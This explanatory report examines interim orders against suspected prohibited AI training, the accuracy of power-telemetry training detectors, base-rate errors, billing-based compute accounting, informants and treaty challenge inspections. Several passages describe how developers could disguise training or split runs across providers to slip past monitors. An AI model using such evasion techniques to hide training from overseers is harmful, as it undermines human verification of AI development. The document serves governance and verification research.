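# Interim measures in investigations of suspected prohibited AI training

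## Suspected prohibited training and the measures an investigator can take

An interim measure is a temporary order that a public authority makes during an investigation, before it has found that anyone broke a rule. In an investigation of AI training, such an order might require a company to keep its records, block a group of chips, freeze a customer's account or switch off a whole building. Any of these measures can affect someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong. No public body is known to have a general mandate to inspect AI training, so evidence of how such orders would work has to come from draft agreements, related areas of law and the few orders that governments have already made against AI companies.

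An AI model here means a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, defines training in a footnote to its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that definition, developers feed large quantities of data into the model while optimization algorithms evaluate its output and improve it. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Its size is the number of calculations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

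Long training runs can crash, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state from which they can resume. A checkpoint is useful evidence for an investigator, and it makes a forced stop much less destructive. It also lets a developer who has been stopped in one place resume training elsewhere.

### Who is involved

The developer designs the run and knows what it is for. The compute provider rents out the chips or runs the data centre that houses them. It can see bills, job schedules and telemetry (power draw, temperature, how busy the chips are), but often cannot see what a customer is computing. It can also switch the chips off. A separate data-centre owner may hold the building and the power supply. Other customers share the site and usually don't know who else is using it. The inspectorate is the public body, national or international, that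 investigates.

One large technology company can be developer, provider and owner at once. At the other extreme, separate parties in different countries hold these roles, and a customer may be training a model for someone else. An order addressed to the wrong party may not stop the training.

### Why act before proof

The plainest reason is speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Add chips and the time falls roughly in proportion.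 At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. (Big clusters lose some efficiency, so call it a day or two.)

The draft treaty's procedure, which its drafters describe as aggressive, gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the treaty's governing council has called for an inspection. The council must agree to the inspection before that period begins. A state that receives a formal query about its compliance has five days to explain itself, and a training run on 10,000 chips could easily finish before the explanation arrived.

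Evidence can disappear even faster, because a developer can delete logs, code and checkpoints in minutes, and routine housekeeping may overwrite them unintentionally. Weights can also be copied elsewhere, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the original chips. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already openly available, and they argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as further training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre as one of the more promising ways to supervise what a model does after training.

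This means an inspectorate has to weigh the harm of waiting for certainty against the harm of stopping lawful work, but it is not evidence that a particular run is prohibited.

### What "prohibited" can mean

Most current AI law regulates the models that companies place on the market rather than the training itself. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example, and its powers are relevant mainly to the widest kind of order. In most countries today, an unannounced training run would not break the law just by being enormous.

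A law, licence condition or agreement could forbid a training run because of its scale, purpose, data or lack of approval. The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies mostly on scale and approval. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit would be 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would have to report it, with the code and data open to review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

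A run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP might be legal or prohibited depending on the paperwork and the method, so an investigator cannot tell which from the number of operations alone. Even a run above the ceiling may be legal, because the draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The definition of a training run is also broad, covering fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large automated searches over training settings, as long as they update the model's parameters.

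No government has adopted this proposal, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist. They call their numbers best guesses. The ceiling is also low by present standards, since they put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The draft is useful here because it is unusually specific about what an inspectorate would look for.

The second example is existing law, and it turns on purpose. In the May 2025 statement BIS warned that a licence may be necessary when someone has "knowledge" that an AI model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction end use or user. It listed three activities:

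- supplying advanced chips to a provider that will train models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo
- changing the use or user of chips already delivered, so that they train models for such parties
- giving support, as a US person, to such training, whether by contract, service or employment

The rules set no FLOP threshold, so a small training run can fall under them and a huge commercial one may not. Strictly, the rules restrict unlicensed help with the training, so the supplier, the provider or an individual engineer may be in breach.

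Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* classes the BIS statement as guidance, not regulation, but says it raises what BIS expects companies to check. The statement's binding force comes from the underlying export regulations. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, or to have reaffirmed it since issuing a much broader rule in November 2026.

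According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), that newer rule requires a licence where a party knows that advanced chips are destined for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". By the MIRI draft's conversion figure, that is about 760 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks at the rate used above. The rule can apply to chips installed years ago if their use changes. It applies whether the customer is training a model or only running one, with a narrow exception for commercial recommender systems. An investigator therefore now has to establish who the customer is and how much computing power it receives.

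Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also removed an earlier control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The rule's legal basis is open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and that BIS had backed a bill, never enacted, to give it authority over remote access. An order based on the new rule could therefore fail in court even if the investigator had every fact right.

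### Four measures, from narrow to wide

A preservation order requires someone to keep specified data, software and hardware unaltered, but not necessarily to hand anything over. Other activity can continue, including the suspected training run. The holder pays for storage and for any machines it cannot reuse. The order is easy to lift, since the holder can resume its normal deletion schedule the next day.

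An access suspension temporarily blocks the use of named chips, jobs, networks or model weights. The suspected job stops while the developer's other work and other customers' jobs continue. A run with a recent checkpoint can resume almost where it left off, but the developer still bears the delay, and someone has to pay for the idle chips. A suspension can also leave the chips running. Scher and Thiergart describe reducing the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips to a level that still lets a finished model answer users in text but makes it inefficient for those chips to join others in a large training run.

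An account pause freezes a customer's account with a compute provider, which stops new jobs, rentals and transfers. Work already running continues unless the inspectorate also suspends it, so a pause alone may not stop the run that raised suspicion. The pause mostly harms the customer, including its unrelated projects. The provider can reopen the account immediately after the pause ends, but it may have rented the capacity to someone else in the meantime.

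A broader shutdown stops a whole facility, provider or model service, including uses that nobody suspects. The interruption harms other customers and the people who depend on them, and restarting the machines does not undo that harm.

A narrow order can lead to a complete shutdown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it disabled the models for all users worldwide. The order concerned access to finished models, not training, but any suspension could have the same result if the provider lacks the tools to carry it out precisely.

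The four measures are listed in order of reach, but an inspectorate need not take them in that order. If a training run will finish tonight, an order to preserve its records won't prevent the model from being completed, so a suspension may have to come first or at the same time. If the run ended last month, there may be nothing left to suspend, but all the records will still need preserving. Investigators can also combine measures, or narrow a wide stop as they learn which chips are relevant. The order in which engineers carry out the measures matters too, because cutting the power can wipe the working memory that a preservation order was meant to save.

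### How strong the evidence is

Statutes and courts have their own tests for each kind of order, but four plain descriptions are enough to start with. In this example, a data centre's operator has declared that the centre only runs existing models for users.

An unexplained signal is a reading that departs from the usual pattern for no known reason. For example, a site's power draw might normally rise and fall with the working day, but then stay high for nine nights. The cause could be training, but it could also be a scientific simulation or a new customer in another time zone, and detectors that rely on such readings make mistakes. At this stage, no evidence implicates a particular person or suggests that a particular rule was broken.

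Reasonable suspicion needs specific facts that connect an identifiable customer or job to an identifiable prohibition. Scher and colleagues note that training, with 2025 methods, needs much higher bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. So if network meters show one customer's chips exchanging far more data than running a model requires, and that customer has no approval to train, investigators have a reason to look at this customer and not at its neighbours.

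In a corroborated case, independent sources agree, and investigators have tested the obvious innocent explanations. The provider's job records might match an employee's account, and an audit might find chip-hours that the records don't explain. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets outsiders check it, and tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. If the unexplained hours are enough for a prohibited run, the operator has a lot to explain.

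A finding is the inspectorate's decision, after hearing the developer, that a training run broke the rule. Once the inspectorate makes a finding, penalties or permanent orders replace the interim measures.

Real texts do not follow this scale neatly. In the MIRI draft, "credible information" is enough to seek an inspection, and "credible evidence" can justify cyber sabotage or a military strike on a data centre. The draft requires such force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the two phrases are worryingly similar for measures that differ so much in severity. In US export control, BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, its register of restricted parties, for training models that could support the military uses in question, even if nobody violated the regulations. Missing information can also raise suspicion. National Law Review reads the November 2026 rule as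 treating a foreign data centre's failure to supply enough information about its customers as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale goes further and reads the failure as creating presumptive knowledge of a violation.

The usefulness of technical evidence depends on the prohibition. Telemetry is directly relevant to a FLOP limit, because power and time limit how many operations a group of chips can have performed. But chip readings can't show that a model is meant for a foreign intelligence service. An investigator needs contracts, messages, the identity of the real customer or a willing witness to show that, and a preservation order may keep the contracts and messages from being destroyed.

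## Experiments on detecting training, and how often a detector is wrong

In the example of the data centre with nine nights of high power draw, someone has to decide whether the reading means training. Three research teams published detectors for this in 2026, and each detector did well on its makers' own test data. But if undeclared training is rare, most of such a detector's flags will still be wrong, and an inspectorate needs to know this before it acts on one.

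### Why training leaves a physical trace

During inference, when a finished model answers a question, the chips carry out a forward pass, running the input through the model's layers to produce text or an image. Training starts with the same forward pass and adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chips work out how a small change to each parameter would change the error in the output. In the optimizer update, they adjust the parameters to reduce that error. The cycle then repeats with new data.

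The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But a busy inference server can keep its chips just as occupied, so a training job doesn't always draw more power than an inference job. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the number of operations per byte fetched from memory was within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to use how the readings change over time as well as how high they are.

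According to Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the optimizer update is the easiest part of training to recognise. During the update, the chip mostly moves parameters in and out of memory and does comparatively little arithmetic, so its current dips briefly. The dip repeats every training cycle, and inference has no optimizer update.

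A large training run also synchronises its chips. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then they all exchange results before any of them starts the next step. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a big cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within fractions of a second, every few seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) recorded this pattern while eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their power draw formed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight. Inference usually lacks these synchronised drops because users' requests start and finish at different times.

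### Three detectors, from the chip to the power meter

Rahman, of MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings don't reveal the model or its data. The pair collected them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

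They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees, to some of the runs and tested it on the rest. It classified 98.21% of 30-second windows correctly. It detected 98.90% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows, or about one in 33, as training (its false-positive rate). On undisguised jobs, accuracy stayed above 99% even for kinds of chip that were absent from the runs used to fit it.

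The program outputs a probability, and whoever runs it decides how high that probability must be to count as a flag, so the false-positive rate is partly a choice. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a low threshold and accept more false flags, and a compute provider to set a higher one to avoid accusing paying customers.

This approach relies on the operator's own software to read the counters, so the results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping a current probe, which an auditor could own, around the power cables of a single H200. They sampled the current about ten million times a second in five-second recordings. Their 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three forms of training, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work. Tested on models it had not seen, their detector told training,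 inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%. The 97% covers all three categories, so it can't be used as a false-positive rate.

An inspectorate may not get that close to the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what a meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect. Companies treat such measurements as proprietary, so the researchers simulated them. In the simulation, one big job takes 90% of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The big job is either training or inference, and the detector has to tell which from five minutes of power readings.

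The detector looks for the beat that training produces in the readings. It cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches across frames for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly. The search allows for some change because real runs speed up and slow down, for instance when one chip overheats and the others wait for it. Astronomers use the same technique to search for gravitational waves. With the threshold set so that 1% of innocent five-minute windows would trigger it, the detector caught every training run when the beat was fairly steady and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test for a beat at a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% at moderate drift.

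The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. In the simulation, detection fell to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second. Kimpson and colleagues chose the 1% false-alarm rate, then found the threshold that produced it on simulated inference. If real inference behaves differently, the same threshold will produce a different rate.

The researchers disguised training in ways their detectors had not learnt to recognise. Detection then ranged from 43% to 100% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and from 48% to 100% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. In the simulation, it ranged from 27% to 100% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87% of the best-hidden runs.

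### Innocent work that looks like training

A detector with a low average false-positive rate can still misclassify some customers' workloads almost every time. In a separate test, with the threshold again set for a 1% false-positive rate, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm. Three were user requests arriving at regular intervals, a chip's power-control circuit switching up and down, and an ordinary non-AI program repeating the same cycle. The other two performed much of the arithmetic of training without updating a model. Every detection rule the researchers tried classified all five as training at least 97% of the time.

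Measurements on a real chip support this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200. The ordinary version wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was processing users' prompts, while the version also trained on examples of disguised training flagged 100% of them. Almost every use of a language model involves processing prompts. Kimpson's recording equipment differed from the original, so this may overstate the problem, but making a detector better at catching disguised training can clearly increase its false alarms.

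In Kimpson's own method, the operator instead declares which jobs the chip will run, an inspector records what those jobs look like, and the detector flags anything different. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it was generating text, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. When Kimpson made the reference recording from a few minutes on one day, the detector also wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

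### What a flag leaves open

The detectors in these studies separate training from other work, but none of the studies tested whether a run was prohibited. Rules on AI training are mostly based on other distinctions. Where a run needs approval, as under the MIRI draft treaty, its power trace looks the same whether or not it was approved. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that a real operator may have permission for some training, and that their detector would detect that training too.

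An inspectorate also can't learn from a flag who ordered the run, because neither a facility meter covering a whole building nor the counters on a single chip record the customer's name.

A flag also doesn't settle how big the run is, which matters for any rule with a FLOP limit. Power and time limit the number of operations, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found this limit to be very loose. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format and the data, so the same power trace is compatible with very different amounts of work. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100 chips, a perfect power meter could not exclude hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's nominal capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because some number formats run faster than the one the operator declared.) With the strictest additional checks, such as re-running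 the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If that figure carried over to the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, even 5.9% of their peak capacity in a 16-bit number format would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

How these detectors would perform on a real frontier cluster is unknown. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in one machine, Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and the facility study tested none. By comparison, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre that draws 150 megawatts and houses 83,000 chips. Detection might be easier at that scale, because synchronised chips produce a stronger beat together than one chip does alone. But the experiments left out some features of large clusters. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many simultaneous users, or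 bulk data processing. The facility detector searched only for beats between 0.3 and 1.7 per second, whereas *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a training cycle of one to ten seconds. The slowest runs would therefore fall below the detector's range unless the inspectorate widened the search.

### How often a flag is right

A false-positive rate of 3.06% means that the detector flags 3.06% of innocent readings, not that 3.06% of its flags are wrong. The number of wrong flags depends on how many innocent readings there are. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.39% of the detector's flags were right, but 62% of the runs in their collection were training. An inspectorate would presumably hope to find a much smaller share of undeclared training, and a larger share of flags would then be wrong if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

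Suppose a monitoring body takes one reading from each of 100,000 clusters, and 1 in 1,000 of them is running undeclared training. Suppose too that the detector performs as well on these clusters as it did in the laboratory.

- 100 clusters are training. The detector flags 98.90% of them, which is about 99.
- 99,900 clusters are not. The detector flags 3.06% of them, which is about 3,057.
- That makes 3,156 flags, of which 99 are right. 99 ÷ 3,156 = 3.1%.

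So although the detector catches nearly every cluster that is training, a flag is right only about 3% of the time, because very few clusters are training. A flag still raises the probability of training from 0.1% to 3.1%.

A flag is much more likely to be right if undeclared training is common. Suppose 1 cluster in 20 is doing it, perhaps because the inspectorate monitors only sites that already look suspicious for other reasons. Then 5,000 of the 100,000 clusters are training without declaring it, and the detector flags 4,945 of them. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 95,000, or 2,907 clusters. Of the 7,852 flags, 63% are right. For 95% of flags to be right, about 37% of the monitored clusters would have to be training without declaring it.

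Nobody knows the real proportion, and both proportions used here are invented. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it came from one laboratory's mix of jobs and will differ for a provider whose customers mostly do something else. A better detector would help less than one might expect. With the simulated facility detector's 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, a flag would be right about 9% of the time if 1 in 1,000 clusters were training. All of these percentages for how often a flag is right count any training, whether or not it is prohibited. The chance that the training is prohibited is lower still wherever some undeclared training is legal.

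### Why repeated readings are not independent evidence

An investigator could respond to a flag by taking more readings. Suppose that the detector flags the same cluster three times, 30 seconds apart, and that 1 in 1,000 clusters is used for training. Each flag is about 32 times as likely from a training cluster as from an innocent one (98.90 ÷ 3.06). If the readings were independent, the investigator could multiply these ratios, and 90 seconds of data from a single sensor would raise the probability of training from 3% after the first flag to 51% after the second and 97% after the third.

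A second flag on the same cluster may add little evidence, because the detector's mistakes tend to repeat. It flags an innocent cluster because something about the work resembles training, and half a minute later the cluster is usually still doing the same work. In Kimpson's test, the detector that misread prompts did so in every window, so a thousand flags would have been no stronger evidence than one. For a less extreme case, suppose that after one flag, an innocent cluster has a 90% chance of another at the next reading and a training cluster has a 98.9% chance. The second flag then raises the probability that the cluster is training from 3.1% to about 3.4%.

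Repetition does help to rule out a momentary glitch. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong, and a continuous monitor needs some such rule. There are 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, so a 3.06% false-positive rate would on average produce 88 flags a day for each innocent chip. (The average is misleading here too, since some chips would get none and others would get hundreds.)

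Longer observation can help more than this if false positives occur at random. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of five-minute windows into a running score and raised an alarm only when the score passed a high threshold. This happened three times in 2,000 simulated days without a big training run. If the test also caught every undeclared run, then at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 an alarm would be correct about 40% of the time, up from 3%. But this calculation assumes that false positives in separate windows are independent, and they warn that a real facility might have a persistent background load that triggers the detector for weeks.

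A second power meter on the same building has the same defect, because a regular stream of user requests would look like training on both. An investigator needs a source that errs for different reasons, such as the provider's job records or an employee's account.

### Which measures a lone flag can support

Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors have to look into an anomaly, but it doesn't establish a violation. Investigators should treat a lone alarm from a training detector in about the same way. On the earlier scale, it is an unexplained signal, and it falls short of reasonable suspicion because it does not connect an identifiable customer to an identifiable prohibition.

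A flag is enough to justify asking the operator what the chips were doing and checking the answer against the telemetry. It can also support a narrow preservation order, limited to the flagged chips and the hours around the flag, for the telemetry, job schedules and account records that would show whether there is an innocent explanation. The order should lapse within days unless other evidence emerges. At 1 in 1,000, about 97% of these orders would go to people who had done no undeclared training, which is tolerable only because the order lets them keep working and costs them little beyond storage. An order to keep every checkpoint and set aside whole machines would need better evidence.

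A single flag cannot support an access suspension, an account pause or a broader shutdown. An inspectorate that suspended every flagged cluster in the first example would stop about 31 clusters that weren't training for each one that was. If 1 in 20 clusters were training, it would stop roughly three that weren't for every five that were, but it still wouldn't know whether any of those five had broken a rule. If the inspectorate fears that a run will finish within a day, it has to find a second source of evidence within hours, because the flag is no more reliable when time is short.

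## Records, informants and inspections as corroboration

The company that houses a flagged cluster can probably tell investigators within hours who rented the chips and for how long, because it needs that information for billing. An invoice can corroborate the flag, but it contains little about what the chips were doing and nothing about why. To learn that, investigators need the developer's own account, people who worked on the run, or a visit to the site.

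### What the provider already holds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what compute providers record about their customers, partly through interviews with six providers. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but providers still need records to bill their customers.

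Some of these records are much harder to fake than others. A customer supplies its own name, address and payment details, and can disguise where it connects from. Heim and colleagues warn that customers could falsify much of this information. The provider's own systems record which chips it allocated and for how many hours, and customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter those entries. An invoice is therefore good evidence that an account used certain chips for a month, but weaker evidence of who controlled it.

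That weakness matters most for rules about who the customer is, such as the US chip controls. A company in one country may rent chips on behalf of a parent company in another. Banks check similar customers through "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a company. Heim and colleagues suggest the same for customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model. Such checks take much longer than finding an invoice, so a provider should do them before it rents out the chips.

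If the suspected developer owns the data centre, there may be no invoice. The developer then keeps the only records of its usage, and investigators should treat them as the developer's own declaration.

### Counting the computation

Billing records also allow "compute accounting", which Heim and colleagues define as estimating how much computation a customer used on a particular cluster. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long the customer had them.

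Suppose an invoice shows one customer renting 1,024 H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, in a 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the customer's software achieves 40% of the rated speed, a percentage called utilisation.

- 1,024 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = about 4.05 × 10^17 operations a second.
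- 10^24 ÷ (4.05 × 10^17) = about 2.47 million seconds, or 29 days.

After 29 days, then, the customer could have passed the MIRI draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. (The earlier figure of 28 hours for 10,000 chips assumed a faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation.)

This total is an upper bound on the size of any single job, because it covers everything the customer ran on those chips. The invoice would look the same whether the 10^24 operations went to one training run, thirty smaller runs, or a chatbot answering users for a month, so investigators still have to establish what the chips were doing.

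The bound also depends on the assumed utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, puts the possible range at below 1% to around 90%. The 1,024 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than 13 days at 90% utilisation, but would need about three years at 1%. Anyone who wants a safe upper bound should therefore assume that the chips ran at full speed in the fastest format suitable for training.

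Calculated that way, the bound is more useful for clearing customers than for accusing them. If the customer rented the 1,024 chips for only five days, it can't have reached 10^24 FLOP on them, even at full speed in the 8-bit format. It could still have broken the draft's rule on approval, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, because these chips would reach that threshold in about seven hours at 40% utilisation.

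A customer can also split a run by training a model partly at one provider and then moving the checkpoint to another, so that neither provider's total reaches the limit. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank transfer so that no single payment triggers a report. They recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer that leaves after ten days may still have had enough chips to reach the limit in thirty. To calculate the run's total, though, an inspectorate would have to combine records from several providers and know which accounts belong to the same customer.

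### Testing the developer's explanation

An obvious next step is to ask the developer. A company that knows what it ran could describe it the same day, although the MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a query and five days to answer it. The answer may be false or omit the suspicious job, but it is still valuable because it commits the developer to an account that investigators can test.

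Baker and colleagues would test it with the stricter kind of compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, which looks for chip time that the declared work doesn't explain. In the 29-day example, suppose the developer declares several permitted runs that total 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, those runs would take about 17 days. That leaves more than 11 days unexplained, enough for another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the declaration is accurate, a run using all of that time would stay under the draft's ceiling but would be 40 times the size at which a run needs approval.

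An honest developer could produce the same gap with inefficient software. At 25% utilisation, the declared runs would take more than 27 days and leave only about a day unexplained. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms. Their remedies include estimating what utilisation a competent developer could achieve on the declared work and checking whether the chips' power readings look like that work throughout the 29 days.

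Investigators also have to check that the declared runs took place. They can repeat randomly chosen segments of a run on chips they trust and see whether the results roughly match. This requires the developer's code, data and checkpoints, and it takes longer than comparing two totals. A developer might also prepare false results that pass a partial repeat. Baker and colleagues think further tests could catch this, but they list those tests among the unsolved research problems.

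### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

An employee may know things that no meter or invoice shows, such as who ordered a run, whether managers knew that it needed approval, and what the finished model was meant to do. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft staff, in the paper describing OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. People who build data centres or supply the chips might also notice a hidden facility.

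A prohibited run could involve far fewer people, especially if its managers choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed, and so the number who could report a violation. Silence from a company's employees is therefore weak evidence that no prohibited run took place.

An informant can be wrong as well. An engineer may see a large job without knowing that the company obtained approval, or may hold a grudge. Rewards encourage more people to come forward but also give people a reason to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently. It therefore helps to ask early for checkable details, such as an account name or the date a job started. If the provider's job records match, the tip becomes much stronger within hours. Nobody can predict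 when a tip will arrive, though it could come before the run begins.

To encourage tips, the MIRI draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stops people from reporting a violation, ban retaliation against them and their families, and require governments to offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues propose a more practical measure for employees under surveillance, in which the company would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

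Investigators can interview people who would never volunteer information. If three engineers describe the same month's work in incompatible ways, at least one of them is mistaken or lying. Interviews need little preparation, so an inspectorate with access to the staff could start within a day or so, but the people it wants to question may use that time to agree on a story. A well-rehearsed lie can go undetected, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews unclear. They also advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

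National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the suspect's cooperation, so they are especially important for finding undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think these agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000, roughly the size of the cluster in the example. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An agency may already have the relevant report, or may need months to get one.

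Reports from national agencies can be hard to rely on. The agencies often won't reveal their sources, so the developer can't answer the allegation properly and a court may not be able to test it. A government might also exaggerate evidence against a rival. Even so, international inspectors have long depended on such reports. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

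### How much a second source adds

In the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, the detector flagged 99 clusters that were training and 3,057 that weren't, so a flag was right about 3% of the time. Suppose investigators then look for a second piece of evidence that is 20 times likelier to turn up when a cluster is training. They might find it for 60% of the training clusters, say, and 3% of the others. (The factor of 20 is invented, as are those percentages. Nobody has measured such a figure for tips or billing records in AI investigations.)

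- The evidence turns up for about 59 of the 99 training clusters and 92 of the 3,057 innocent ones. The probability that one of these clusters is training is 59 ÷ 151, or about 39%.
- A second such item turns up for about 36 of the 59 and fewer than 3 of the 92. The probability is now about 93%.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If investigators look for the first item and don't find it, the probability falls from about 3% to 1.3%, which gives the inspectorate a good reason to spend its time elsewhere.

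The calculation works only if each new item is still 20 times more likely for a training cluster than for an innocent one, given the earlier evidence. Suppose the first item is an employee's tip and the second is an intelligence report. If the agency heard the story from that same employee, its report would exist whenever the tip did, whether or not the story was true, so the probability would stay at 39%. Investigators who counted the report as separate evidence might wrongly put it at 93%.

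Two pieces of evidence can share a cause even when neither source has repeated the other. The detector might wrongly flag a university running a climate simulation on 1,000 synchronised chips, and the university would also have a large invoice covering several weeks. Large invoices may be 20 times as common among training clusters as among all other customers, but only twice as common as among the innocent customers that the detector flags. In that case, the invoice would raise the probability from 3% to about 6%, not 39%.

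Investigators should therefore ask how and when each source got its information. An employee who came forward before anyone at the company had heard of the investigation is more convincing than one who did so after inspectors began asking questions. Even if the 93% figure were correct, the inspectorate would still have to check the register of approvals or identify the real customer before it could call the training prohibited.

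### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Under Article X of the MIRI draft treaty, "credible information" about dangerous AI activity can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A government can request one, or analysts at the treaty's technical body can bring the matter to its Executive Council. The council may first ask for more information or decide to do nothing, and it can approve an inspection only by consensus.

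A country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, other governments may watch the site, and officials from a member country may inspect people and vehicles as they leave. Both the country under inspection and the country that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors. That could cause delay, so the technical body would keep lists of acceptable people in advance. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

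No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. If all 100,000 clusters in the example were in one country, the inspectors could visit fewer than 1% of the ones the detector flagged. Two further independent items of evidence would narrow the flagged clusters to fewer than 40, and 20 visits would cover about half of them. The limit therefore more or less forces the inspectorate to corroborate a flag before requesting an inspection.

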